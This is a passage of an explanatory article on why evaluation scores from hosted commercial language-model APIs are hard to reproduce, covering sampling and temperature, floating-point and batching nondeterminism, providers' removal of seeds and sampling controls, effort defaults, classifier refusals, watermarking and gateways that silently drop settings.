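# Reproducing evaluation scores from closed commercial model APIs

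## How a hosted model answers, and what it means to reproduce a score

Evaluation scores are the usual evidence for what a language model can do. An evaluator gives the model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, then grades the answers and reports the share that were right. Reproducing the score means repeating the test and getting the same result. This is harder with many of the most capable models because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it, so the evaluator never has a copy. The same request, sent twice, can also return different answers.

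A closed model is a model whose developer does not release its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, so outsiders can use it only through servers run by the developer or a partner. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are current examples. Programs send requests to the model and receive its answers through an API (application programming interface). The serving stack behind the API is the hardware, software and settings that turn a request into an answer, and outsiders can see almost none of it.

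Anyone can download an open-weight model, by contrast, and run it on their own machines. This gives the evaluator control over the serving stack but does not guarantee repeatable results. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Randomness In Large Language Models* that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary APIs, and that even local runs of open-weight models depend on the complete hardware and software stack.

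### From prompt to tokens

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. When a request arrives, software on the server converts the prompt into tokens, and the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible next one. These scores are the logits. They can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

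$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between logits, which favours the most likely token, while dividing by a large $T$ flattens the distribution.

Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

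| Temperature | "yes" | "no" | "maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | about 2 in a billion |

A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that software accepting this setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

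At any higher temperature, the software samples a token. A pseudo-random number generator (an algorithm whose output looks random) produces a number between 0 and 1. The software lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. In the example at temperature 1, "yes" covers 0 to 0.665 and "no" covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 yields "no". At temperature 0.5, the same draw yields "yes".

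A seed fixes the random number generator's starting point and therefore its whole sequence of draws. The same probabilities and the same draws give the same tokens, so sampling is repeatable in principle. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script to demonstrate this with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, an early open-weight model. On an ordinary processor, with matching software and the same seed, both copies should sample the same text. But a seed doesn't fix the probabilities. If they shift slightly between two requests, a draw near the boundary between "yes" and "no" can select "yes" the first time and "no" the second.

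Two more settings limit which tokens the sampler can draw. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p as "nucleus sampling". With either setting, the sampler discards the other tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. In the toy example, with top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, the sampler discards "maybe" and keeps "yes" and "no", whose probabilities total 0.910 and are rescaled to 0.731 and 0.269.

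Holtzman and colleagues wanted a better way to sample because GPT-2 fell into repetitive loops when they had it produce the most probable text it could. Sampling from the full vocabulary made the output incoherent, because it included the long tail of individually unlikely tokens. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to make results repeatable may therefore not be testing the model at its best.

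After the software picks a token, it appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, so each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

Many current models use this loop to generate a long stretch of reasoning before they begin the answer. OpenAI states in its developer documentation that its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these reasoning tokens for one request. Customers pay for the tokens, but the API does not show them. Anthropic's customers get at most a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text, according to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Evaluators of these models therefore cannot read the reasoning behind a benchmark answer, which may run to twenty thousand tokens even when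 the answer is one word. They also cannot switch the reasoning off on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, one of several limits that providers place on settings.

### What happens when two tokens nearly tie

If the toy logits are instead 2.000 for "yes" and 1.999 for "no", with "maybe" still at 0, greedy decoding gives "yes" every time. If a tiny numerical difference somewhere in the computation then lowers the logit of "yes" by 0.002, to 1.998, greedy decoding gives "no" every time. At temperature 1, the same change would have little effect, lowering the probability of "yes" only from 46.85% to 46.80%. Temperature zero removes random sampling, but the answer then depends entirely on which of two almost equal logits is larger.

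Such disturbances come from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the last digits of the result. For example, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 come out slightly different. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran open-weight models with greedy decoding on several hardware set-ups and looked at where two answers to the same question first differed. At that point, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one answer, while in the other "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

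Rounding can account for the gap of nearly six percentage points. In logits, the gap is $\ln(49.75/43.91) \approx 0.125$. The models were running in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step closes the gap for logits of that size.

From that point on, one text continues from "know" and the other from "have", and the model computes every later logit from a different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) turns this into a measure, the first-divergence index. Two machines answer the same problem with greedy decoding, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the tokens they produce at position $t$. The index is the first position where the tokens differ:

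$$d = \min\{t : a_t \neq b_t\}$$

If the outputs never differ, $d$ counts as infinite. After position $d$ the two texts have already split, so the number of differing words reveals little about the size of the original disturbance. On a closed reasoning model an outsider often cannot find $d$, because the split may lie thousands of tokens before the first visible word. An outsider can sometimes infer that a split occurred from the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI returns with each response. If two identical requests return different counts, the hidden texts must have differed.

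How much this affects a model depends on how often no next token is close to certain. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, each on a single chip, and gave them exam questions alongside varying sets of other questions. They recorded how much each token's probability changed from run to run, up to the point where the answers diverged. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 changed much less. The softmax formula explains the smaller changes near 0 and 1. At temperature 1, a small change $\delta$ in a token's logit changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which approaches zero as $p$ nears 0 or 1.

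The disturbances were about the same size in all four models. So Fu and colleagues infer that when one model's benchmark results are less stable than another's, it is probably because the model more often has leading tokens that are nearly tied, or because it writes longer answers. Both seem to apply to reasoning models, which write long answers and, as Yuan and colleagues found, often have two leading tokens very close in probability.

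### Four sources of variation

Deliberate sampling is the plainest reason why a repeated test gives a different score, and the only one that temperature zero removes.

Even without sampling, numerical differences in serving remain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows them on a closed model, GPT-4.1. The test repeatedly sent the model the single-letter prompt "x" for two weeks and logged the probabilities the API returned instead of the text. These probabilities varied between identical requests. Successive requests may reach different machines, and the arithmetic for one request can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this batch effect as the main explanation. Some models also send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and Coqueret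 and colleagues list this routing as a separate cause. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the routing rule can be deterministic while its results still depend on the batch, so variation from routing can also come from serving.

The provider can also replace the served model or alter it under the same name. The resulting change in behaviour over time is called drift. An evaluator can average over the fluctuations described above by repeating requests, but once the model has changed, further requests cannot reproduce the earlier model's behaviour.

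The score also depends on the evaluator's prompt wording, the code that extracts an answer from the response, the length limit, and the grader. The length limit is easy to overlook. If a reasoning model reaches it before the answer begins, OpenAI's API returns an incomplete response, possibly with no visible text, and a test script that doesn't check for this will mark the question wrong. OpenAI recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Two evaluators who set different limits can get different scores from the same model.

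Graders that are themselves language models (LLM-as-a-judge) add further variation. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* treats this kind of grading as a source of instability alongside the generation of answers. If the judge is a closed model, sampling, serving differences and drift can change its verdicts too. Tests of agents, models that act through software tools, also depend on the state of the outside world. Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a customer-service agent, where a few differing tokens decide whether it looks up an order or escalates the case to a human. After that, the two runs are working with different information. A live web page or database can also make the runs differ, even if the model produces the same tokens both times.

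### Three standards of reproduction

Whether a score has been reproduced depends on what had to stay the same. Machine-learning researchers distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, using terms that go back to *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020). *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2022) illustrates them with a study that compares two image classifiers. A repeat of the study achieves outcome reproducibility if every image gets the same label as before. It achieves analysis reproducibility if the labels differ but the same analysis still shows the same classifier to be better. It achieves interpretation reproducibility if a different analysis, such as one that uses another measure of accuracy, supports the original conclusion.

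*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) relaxes the outcome standard to a result that is the same or "adequately similar". For hosted models the difficulty is in the word "adequately", and it takes a number to settle it. Three standards, adapted from these, fit API scores:

- **Identical text:** the repeat returns the same tokens for every question.
- **Same score:** the repeat gives a score within an error that the evaluator stated beforehand.
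- **Same conclusion:** the repeat supports the same decision, for example about which of two models is better.

Reproducing the exact text also reproduces the score and the conclusion, as long as the grading and analysis stay the same. But either the score or the conclusion can be reproduced without the other. Suppose an evaluator reports 71% for model A and 64% for model B, each with a stated error of two points. If a second laboratory gets 68% and 61%, both scores fall outside the error, but A still leads by seven points. If the original scores were instead 65% and 64%, and the second laboratory gets 64% and 65%, both scores fall within the error, but the ranking is reversed.

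Someone debugging a test script needs identical or nearly identical text. Hydari and Iqbal recommend greedy or seeded runs for this, because they help to show whether a change in behaviour came from the prompt, the parser or the model version. A leaderboard operator needs the same score and, where the table ranks one model above another, the same conclusion. A safety evaluator may only have to establish whether a model's success rate on some dangerous task is above a threshold. If the threshold is 20%, the evaluator doesn't need to distinguish a rate of 5% from 8%, but does need to distinguish 19% from 21%, which requires a much smaller standard error (the typical distance between an estimated score and the value it estimates).

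For measurement, it is a mistake to treat identical text as the gold standard and the other two standards as concessions. An exact repeat of one greedy run also repeats whatever luck that run had on its near ties, and Gundersen and colleagues warn that getting the same outcome every time does not make a finding robust. Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators who have the resources to sample at a temperature above zero, run the test several times, and report the mean accuracy with error bars. Identical text is also the hardest standard to check after the fact, because it requires the original answers. Gundersen and colleagues cite a 2018 count that found only 4% of AI studies had shared theirs.

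## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let an evaluator set

In late 2023, an evaluator testing OpenAI's newest models could set the temperature, top-p value and seed, and each response included a code identifying the configuration that produced it. Providers have since withdrawn most of these features. On the strongest models of late 2026, the evaluator chooses the model, prompt, tools, output limit and effort level, and the provider controls the sampling.

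### OpenAI's seed and fingerprint

OpenAI introduced the `seed` parameter and the `system_fingerprint` field in November 2023 for one GPT-4 model and one GPT-3.5 model. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) recommends choosing any integer as the seed, sending it with every request, keeping the prompt and all other settings the same, and comparing the returned fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that served the request. OpenAI expected to update the configuration a few times a year. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

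In OpenAI's own demonstration, five identical requests produced four different texts. Each request asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a short news item about a journey to Mars, at temperature 0 with the seed 123, and all five responses carried the same fingerprint. One response was different from its first line onward. The other four shared their first two sentences and split in the third, where one mentioned NASA and the rest mentioned "scientists and engineers".

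OpenAI also measured the distance in meaning between the first answer and the other four. The average was 0.045, compared with 0.114 for five requests without a seed, and OpenAI credited the seed with the improvement. But the unseeded requests ran at temperature 0.7 and the seeded ones at 0, so the effect of the seed can't be separated from that of the temperature. At temperature 0, there is also hardly any random sampling for a seed to make repeatable.

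Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through Azure, promised less. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when seed and fingerprint match, and that requests with a larger output limit are generally less deterministic. That fits the mechanism described earlier, since every extra token is another chance for two outputs to diverge. The newest models Microsoft lists as supporting the feature are GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

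Users on OpenAI's developer forum were harsher. _j (2025) called the seed a "false promise" because it doesn't stop token probabilities from shifting between runs. Another thread, *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed*, includes a complaint that most models had stopped returning a working fingerprint.

OpenAI has since archived its instructions. *Create chat completion*, the reference for OpenAI's older text API, marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. OpenAI recommends its Responses API for new projects, but the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that this API has no seed and asks what replaces it. Another user suggested setting top-p to one millionth so that the model can choose only the most likely token, but this no longer works on OpenAI's strongest models.

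Losing the fingerprint may matter more than losing the seed. The seed only helped with random draws, while a working fingerprint let an evaluator see that something on the server had changed between two runs. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, with the weights unchanged, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). An evaluator who missed that notice would have needed something like a fingerprint to detect the change.

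### OpenAI's reasoning models and temperature

OpenAI restricted temperature on its reasoning models early. In February 2025, MrJarnould, a user of OpenAI's Python library, reported in *CLI erroneously sends unsupported parameters (temperature/top_p) to the o3-mini model* that the command-line tool was sending temperature and top-p values that the user had not set, and that the new o3-mini model returned an error. The same command worked with both values set to 1.

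For the GPT-6 family, what an evaluator can set depends on reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and the request for log probabilities when they run a model at any effort other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so an evaluator cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but an evaluator who wants temperature 0 has to turn reasoning off, and the resulting score is for a weaker way of using the model.

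Researchers detected small numerical fluctuations in GPT-4.1 by recording the log probabilities that its API returned. GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide log probabilities, so they would have only text and token counts, which are much less sensitive to such fluctuations.

When a request leaves out the effort, the rule applies to the default effort, which OpenAI has changed several times. Models before GPT-5.1 default to medium, GPT-5.1 defaults to none, and GPT-5.5 defaults to medium again. *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* complains that, as a result, a request that sets a temperature but no effort works on GPT-5.4 and fails on GPT-5.5.

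### Claude after Opus 4.6

Anthropic's API never relied on a seed, and its current list of request parameters contains none. Until early 2026 it did accept any temperature from 0 to 1. The parameter notes in Anthropic's Ruby library give the present rule for every model released after Claude Opus 4.6:

- A temperature of 1.0 passes, and any other value returns an error.
- A top-p of 0.99 or more passes, and anything lower returns an error.
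- Any top-k value at all returns an error.

The permitted values are there so that old code that sends the defaults keeps running. The same notes include an older warning that even a temperature of 0.0 would not make results fully deterministic.

According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic introduced the restriction with Claude Opus 4.7 in April and extended it to Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. In August it also removed the three parameters from the message functions of its Python library, so an old test script can fail before it sends a request.

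Anthropic has also reduced evaluators' control over reasoning, which it calls thinking. On Claude Opus 5, an evaluator could still disable thinking at high effort or below. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists the removal of this option as a breaking change. Trying to disable thinking now returns an error, and so does setting a fixed budget of thinking tokens. Thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2 as well. The model adjusts how much it thinks on each question, and the evaluator can only raise or lower the amount with the effort setting.

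Two lesser controls that helped with grading, prefilling and forcing the model to call a particular tool, have gone too. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it, which evaluators used to do in multiple-choice tests. Anthropic's example asks for the Greek name for the sun and begins the reply with "The best answer is (", which makes the model very likely to continue with a letter. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that both controls return an error on those models. Anthropic's replacements are instructions in the prompt and a mode that makes tool calls match a fixed format. An evaluator who relied on prefilling now needs a parser for free text or a new answer format, and either can change the score.

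### Gemini accepts settings and ignores them

Google still documents a seed parameter. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a Gemini model with a fixed seed makes a "best effort" to repeat its response, but this isn't guaranteed. Changing the temperature can change the response even with the same seed. The sample code in the Japanese version, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, sets the temperature to 0 and the seed to 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

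That temperature would have no effect on two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google's migration guide lists temperature, top-p and top-k as deprecated for both, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach. The API vendor EvoLink quotes Google's wording, "are deprecated and ignored", and notes that the request still succeeds without a warning. An evaluator who moves the sample code from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash therefore gets answers at Google's own sampling settings, while the log records temperature 0. Google's notice also covers future model generations, so anyone testing Gemini 4 should check the rule again.

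OpenAI and Anthropic handle the same situation better because they return an error. The error is annoying, but a test that stops is easier to fix than one that finishes under the wrong settings.

### Reasons for removing the controls, and against

Anthropic's release notes and OpenAI's GPT-6 guide state the new rules without giving a reason. The closest to an explanation is advice about Gemini 3, relayed by a personal blog (rschandrastechblog, 2026), to leave the temperature at 1.0 for best performance because lower values may cause instability.

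That advice is plausible, because Holtzman and colleagues saw GPT-2 fall into loops when they made it write the most probable text. Evaluators also lose less reproducibility than it seems, because temperature 0 never guaranteed identical text from a hosted model. Many people assumed it did, ran a benchmark once and reported the result without an error estimate. When everyone has to sample at the provider's setting, two laboratories' settings can differ in one fewer way, and both laboratories test the model that customers use.

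Without control over temperature, however, evaluators lose a debugging aid and have to pay for more runs to average out variation that a low setting would have removed. Scores from 2024 often come from temperature 0, and evaluators can't use that setting on Claude Opus 5.5 to make a like-for-like comparison. Safety researchers also can't sample at several temperatures, which is one way to look for rare behaviour.

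For estimating a benchmark score alone, the case for removing sampling controls seems stronger than the case for keeping them, because repeated sampling is the sounder method either way. That argument does not apply to log probabilities and fingerprints. They gave evaluators information about the server without changing how the model sampled, so better performance cannot explain their removal.

### What an evaluator can fix, observe and not see

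The table sets out the position for recent models from each provider.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 | Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator can fix** | Model ID, effort, output limit, prompt, tools | Model ID, effort, output limit, prompt, tools (but cannot force a tool call) | Model ID, thinking level, output limit, prompt, tools |
| **Sampling settings** | No choice of temperature or top-p; seed deprecated | Temperature 1 only; top-p 0.99 or above; no top-k; no seed | Temperature, top-p and top-k ignored; Google documents seed as best effort |
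| **Evaluator can only observe** | Returned model name, stop reason, reasoning and cached token counts, service tier used | Returned model name, stop reason, refusal category, thinking token count | Returned model version, stop reason, token counts |
| **Hidden** | Batching, hardware, numerical precision, contents of caches | The same | The same |

Even the items in the top row are less fixed than they look. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot as `gpt-6-astra`, with no date, whereas older names such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` included one.

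The same output limit also allows different amounts of text on different models, because models split text into tokens differently. Claude Sonnet 5 produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor for the same text, so a limit of 16,000 tokens holds only as much text as about 12,300 tokens did before. An evaluator who keeps the old limit will cut off more answers.

Evaluators can also see only part of how some features work. Providers cache the processed beginning of a prompt so that later requests with the same beginning cost less. OpenAI returns the number of cached tokens, but the evaluator cannot see which machine computed them or when. An evaluator can also ask OpenAI for a particular service tier, and the response includes the tier that handled the request, which may be different.

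### Effort levels and their defaults

Evaluators now use the effort setting to control much of what they once controlled with temperature and thinking budgets, and it affects the answer far more than those settings did. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both offer levels named low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but these names do not correspond to fixed amounts of reasoning.

An evaluator who doesn't set the effort level gets the default, and defaults change between versions. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a test script that leaves the level unset and changes only the model name compares Opus 5 at high with Opus 5.5 at medium. Setting both to high removes that mismatch, but Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 still tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max. Both comparisons are valid. Using the defaults compares the products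 as delivered, while matching the levels compares the models at a given setting, and a score reported without the effort level doesn't show which comparison was made.

Default effort settings also differ among one provider's current models. The comparison in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the default as high for Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, and medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. An evaluator who ranks the four without setting the effort runs two of them at a higher setting than the other two.

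Published scores also come from different effort levels, which aren't always stated. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 49.1% at xhigh effort on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming by agents. The same row lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1% with medium effort and gives no effort level for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. A default request runs Fable 5.2 at high effort, one level below xhigh, so an outsider who tries to reproduce the 49.1% that way may attribute any shortfall to chance.

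### Refusals and fallback models

Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers alongside its recent models to check requests, and responses as the model writes them, for forbidden content. If a classifier flags either one, the API returns HTTP status 200 (success) with "refusal" as the stop reason and usually a category such as cybersecurity or biology. A test script that checks only the status code will treat the refusal as an ordinary answer and mark the question wrong.

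Suppose a model answers 140 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and 40 incorrectly, and a classifier blocks the other 20. The score is 70% if blocked questions count as errors and 77.8% (140 out of 180) if they are left out. The lower score reflects what a customer gets. Leaving out the blocked questions comes closer to measuring what the model can do, but the result is biased if those questions were harder or easier than the rest. Either method is legitimate as long as the evaluator reports the number of blocked questions.

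Anthropic offers an optional third way to treat refusals. With the `fallbacks` parameter, its servers pass a refused request to another model, which Anthropic selects by category of refusal in the "default" mode. If the substitute gets 12 of the 20 blocked questions right, the score becomes 152 out of 200, or 76%, but it combines answers from more than one model. Fallback isn't available through Anthropic's half-price batch service, so a laboratory that uses that service cannot reproduce the 76%. The feature is sensible for a business that needs an answer, but it should stay off in an evaluation unless the evaluator wants to measure the combined system.

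Refusals most affect the questions that matter to safety evaluators. Claude Opus 5 had a cybersecurity classifier, and Opus 5.5 added one for biology. Anthropic may also decline requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer, and some older benchmark prompts that ask for full working might come close to doing this. Because the classifiers also check text during generation, one response to a question could be refused and another completed if only the first includes prohibited material.

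Which classifiers apply can depend on the user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes two models with the same capabilities. Fable 5 is widely available and has the classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available to a limited group and has none. An evaluator using Fable 5 may therefore be unable to reproduce a Mythos 5 score on dangerous biology questions.

OpenAI does something similar through access programmes for approved cybersecurity defenders. If a request does not name a programme, the API selects one based on the model and the customer's permissions, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. On some models, the same request gives an approved laboratory the defenders' tier and an unapproved one standard access. The only sign of this in the unapproved laboratory's response is an empty value in one field.

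### Watermarked text

New Claude models have put a hidden statistical watermark in their text since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. On 3 November Anthropic extended the watermark to several models already in use, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

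The watermark changes the random draw that picks each token. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the preceding few words now replace the random number generator. The model's token probabilities stay the same, and the watermark has no effect where only one continuation makes sense, such as the answer to 2 + 2. Someone with the key can later check whether a long text follows the pattern the key would have produced.

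Watermarking probably doesn't change average scores. Anthropic found no effect on content, creativity or readability in internal tests. Google DeepMind, whose published method Anthropic adapted, served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Those tests concern quality and do not show whether repeated answers are independent. When an evaluator asks the same question ten times, the usual statistics treat the ten answers as independent draws. If a fixed key and the preceding words completely determined every choice, identical requests would tend to give the same answer, and ten attempts would contain less information than ten independent ones. Anthropic has not explained whether some other source of randomness keeps repeated answers independent. An evaluator can check by sending one open-ended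 prompt many times and seeing whether the answers vary as much as independent draws would.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that text from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and other older models that still accept sampling settings may not reliably carry the watermark when a request sets a non-default value. An evaluator who runs Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0 may therefore be testing unmarked text, while the model's ordinary users receive marked text.

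### Settings that disappear on the way

Many evaluators send requests through a software library or a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. Either can change a request before it reaches the model.

Anthropic rejects a request to Claude Opus 4.7 that sets the temperature to 0.5. The same request succeeds through the gateway OpenRouter because OpenRouter silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for this model, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. It also ignores the reasoning effort setting without returning an error, so an evaluator has to change the effort through the verbosity setting instead. Reasoning stays off unless the request turns it on.

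A library can drop a setting because of an ordinary programming mistake. Agno, a Python library for building AI agents, used to check whether a temperature had been set by testing whether its value counted as true, and Python treats zero as false. Agno therefore passed a temperature of 0.1 to Claude but dropped a temperature of 0, so the API used its default of about 1. Users who chose 0 to minimize randomness got close to the maximum. Agno has since fixed the bug, but results reported at temperature 0 with the earlier version are still mislabeled.

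The same script can also run in one laboratory and fail in another because they have different versions of a library. LiteLLM, another widely used gateway, recognised OpenAI's reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5". When GPT-6 Astra appeared, existing versions treated it as a non-reasoning model and passed on the temperature setting, so OpenAI rejected the request.

Resellers are even riskier. APIYI, which resells access to GPT-6 Astra, tested its own routes to the model. Its official routes correctly returned an error when a request set the temperature. Codex_Reverse, an alternative route that looked cheaper, accepted the temperature but ignored it. It also ignored the output limit, producing 403 tokens when the limit was 20. The more serious problem for an evaluator is that instructions in the system message, where they usually go, had no effect in any of three attempts, though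 they worked in all three on the official routes, so a benchmark run through Codex_Reverse would have tested the model without its instructions.

An evaluator can detect most of these faults by sending a request that should fail. Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error when a request includes a temperature of 0, so an answer means that something between the script and Anthropic removed the setting. The evaluator can test the output limit by setting it to 20 tokens and counting the tokens returned. Neither check works for temperature on Gemini 3.6 Flash, because Google itself discards the value. For a model that accepts temperature, the evaluator can ask for a random word twenty times at 0 and twenty times at 1. If both sets are equally varied, the setting isn't reaching the model.

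## One thousand identical requests at temperature zero: why the answers differ

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. Greedy decoding should have produced the same text every time.

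All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72. Two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical.

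Both continuations are true, and a grader would accept either. The ratio of 992 to 8 measures how often something on the server reversed the order of two nearly equal logits. It doesn't measure the model's probabilities for the two phrases, because greedy decoding never samples.

### Why the order of an addition matters

Computers round because they store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, the exact result is 1,234, which it stores as 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which it stores as 1,240, so the order of addition changes the result.

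Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$. The three-digit example is close to practice, since many models run in bfloat16, which keeps the equivalent of two to three decimal digits, although the software usually keeps running totals in a more precise format.

Longer sums have more possible results. Thinking Machines added eight numbers that should cancel to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0000000001, with their negatives) 10,000 times, shuffling them each time, and got 102 different totals. All were tiny, but a language model adds up lists of thousands of numbers in every layer, for every token.

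Rounding explains how two answers to one prompt can differ. It does not explain why the order of addition would change between identical requests.

### The race between threads

Many people had blamed variation in the order in which the processor adds numbers. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do arithmetic on many cores at once. When several cores contribute to one total, the software can use an atomic add, an instruction that includes every contribution but adds them in whatever order the cores finish. Finishing times vary slightly, so the order of addition would vary too, which would change the rounding and eventually the answer. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *A question on determinism* attributed the variation to "inherent non determinism in GPU calculations", which occasionally changes the chosen token when the top two candidates are close.

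The part about close tokens is right, but the part about GPUs is mostly wrong. With a few lines of code, Thinking Machines multiplied two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of random numbers on a GPU, then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times. Every result was bit-for-bit identical to the first. The test used floating-point numbers and many cores working at once, so those two factors alone do not produce variation.

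The forward pass, which turns the text so far into logits, usually contains no atomic adds. A busy server has enough separate sums to compute that each core can take a whole one. When cores must share a sum, the software can still fix the order of addition. For example, to add 100 numbers, five cores can each add 20, and a final step can combine the five partial sums in the same order every time.

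Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also state in *LLM-42* that the forward pass uses no atomic adds, and Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) call them uncommon there in *God Does Not Play Dice*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large open-weight model, locates the problem mainly in the backward pass, which is needed for training but never run during evaluation.

### From server load to a different word

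The server would return the same answers if it received the same set of requests again, grouped in the same way. But an evaluator controls only one of those requests. The others come from other users, and their number changes from moment to moment.

Servers group requests into batches because adding a request barely slows the others. When Gond and colleagues added an eleventh request to a batch of ten, total output rose from 845 to 931 tokens per second, so each request ran as fast as before. The server adds requests as they arrive and removes them as their answers finish, so the batch size can change many times during a 1,000-token answer.

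On a GPU, the result for one request can depend on the rest of the batch, even though mathematically the result for each request's row of numbers doesn't depend on the other rows. Thinking Machines showed this with a short script that multiplied a single row of 4,096 numbers by a large matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows beginning with that same row by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect, because it adds thousands of products, some as large as a million, that mostly cancel out. But rerunning the script on the same machine gives the same discrepancy each time, so a race between cores cannot be the cause.

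The small program that carries out one such operation on the GPU is called a kernel. A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result stays the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Most standard kernels aren't, and this leads from server traffic to a different word in five steps:

1. Other users' traffic sets the batch size at the moment the model computes a token.
2. The batch size determines how the kernel divides each sum among the GPU's cores.
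3. A different division adds the numbers in a different order, so rounding changes the last digits of the result.
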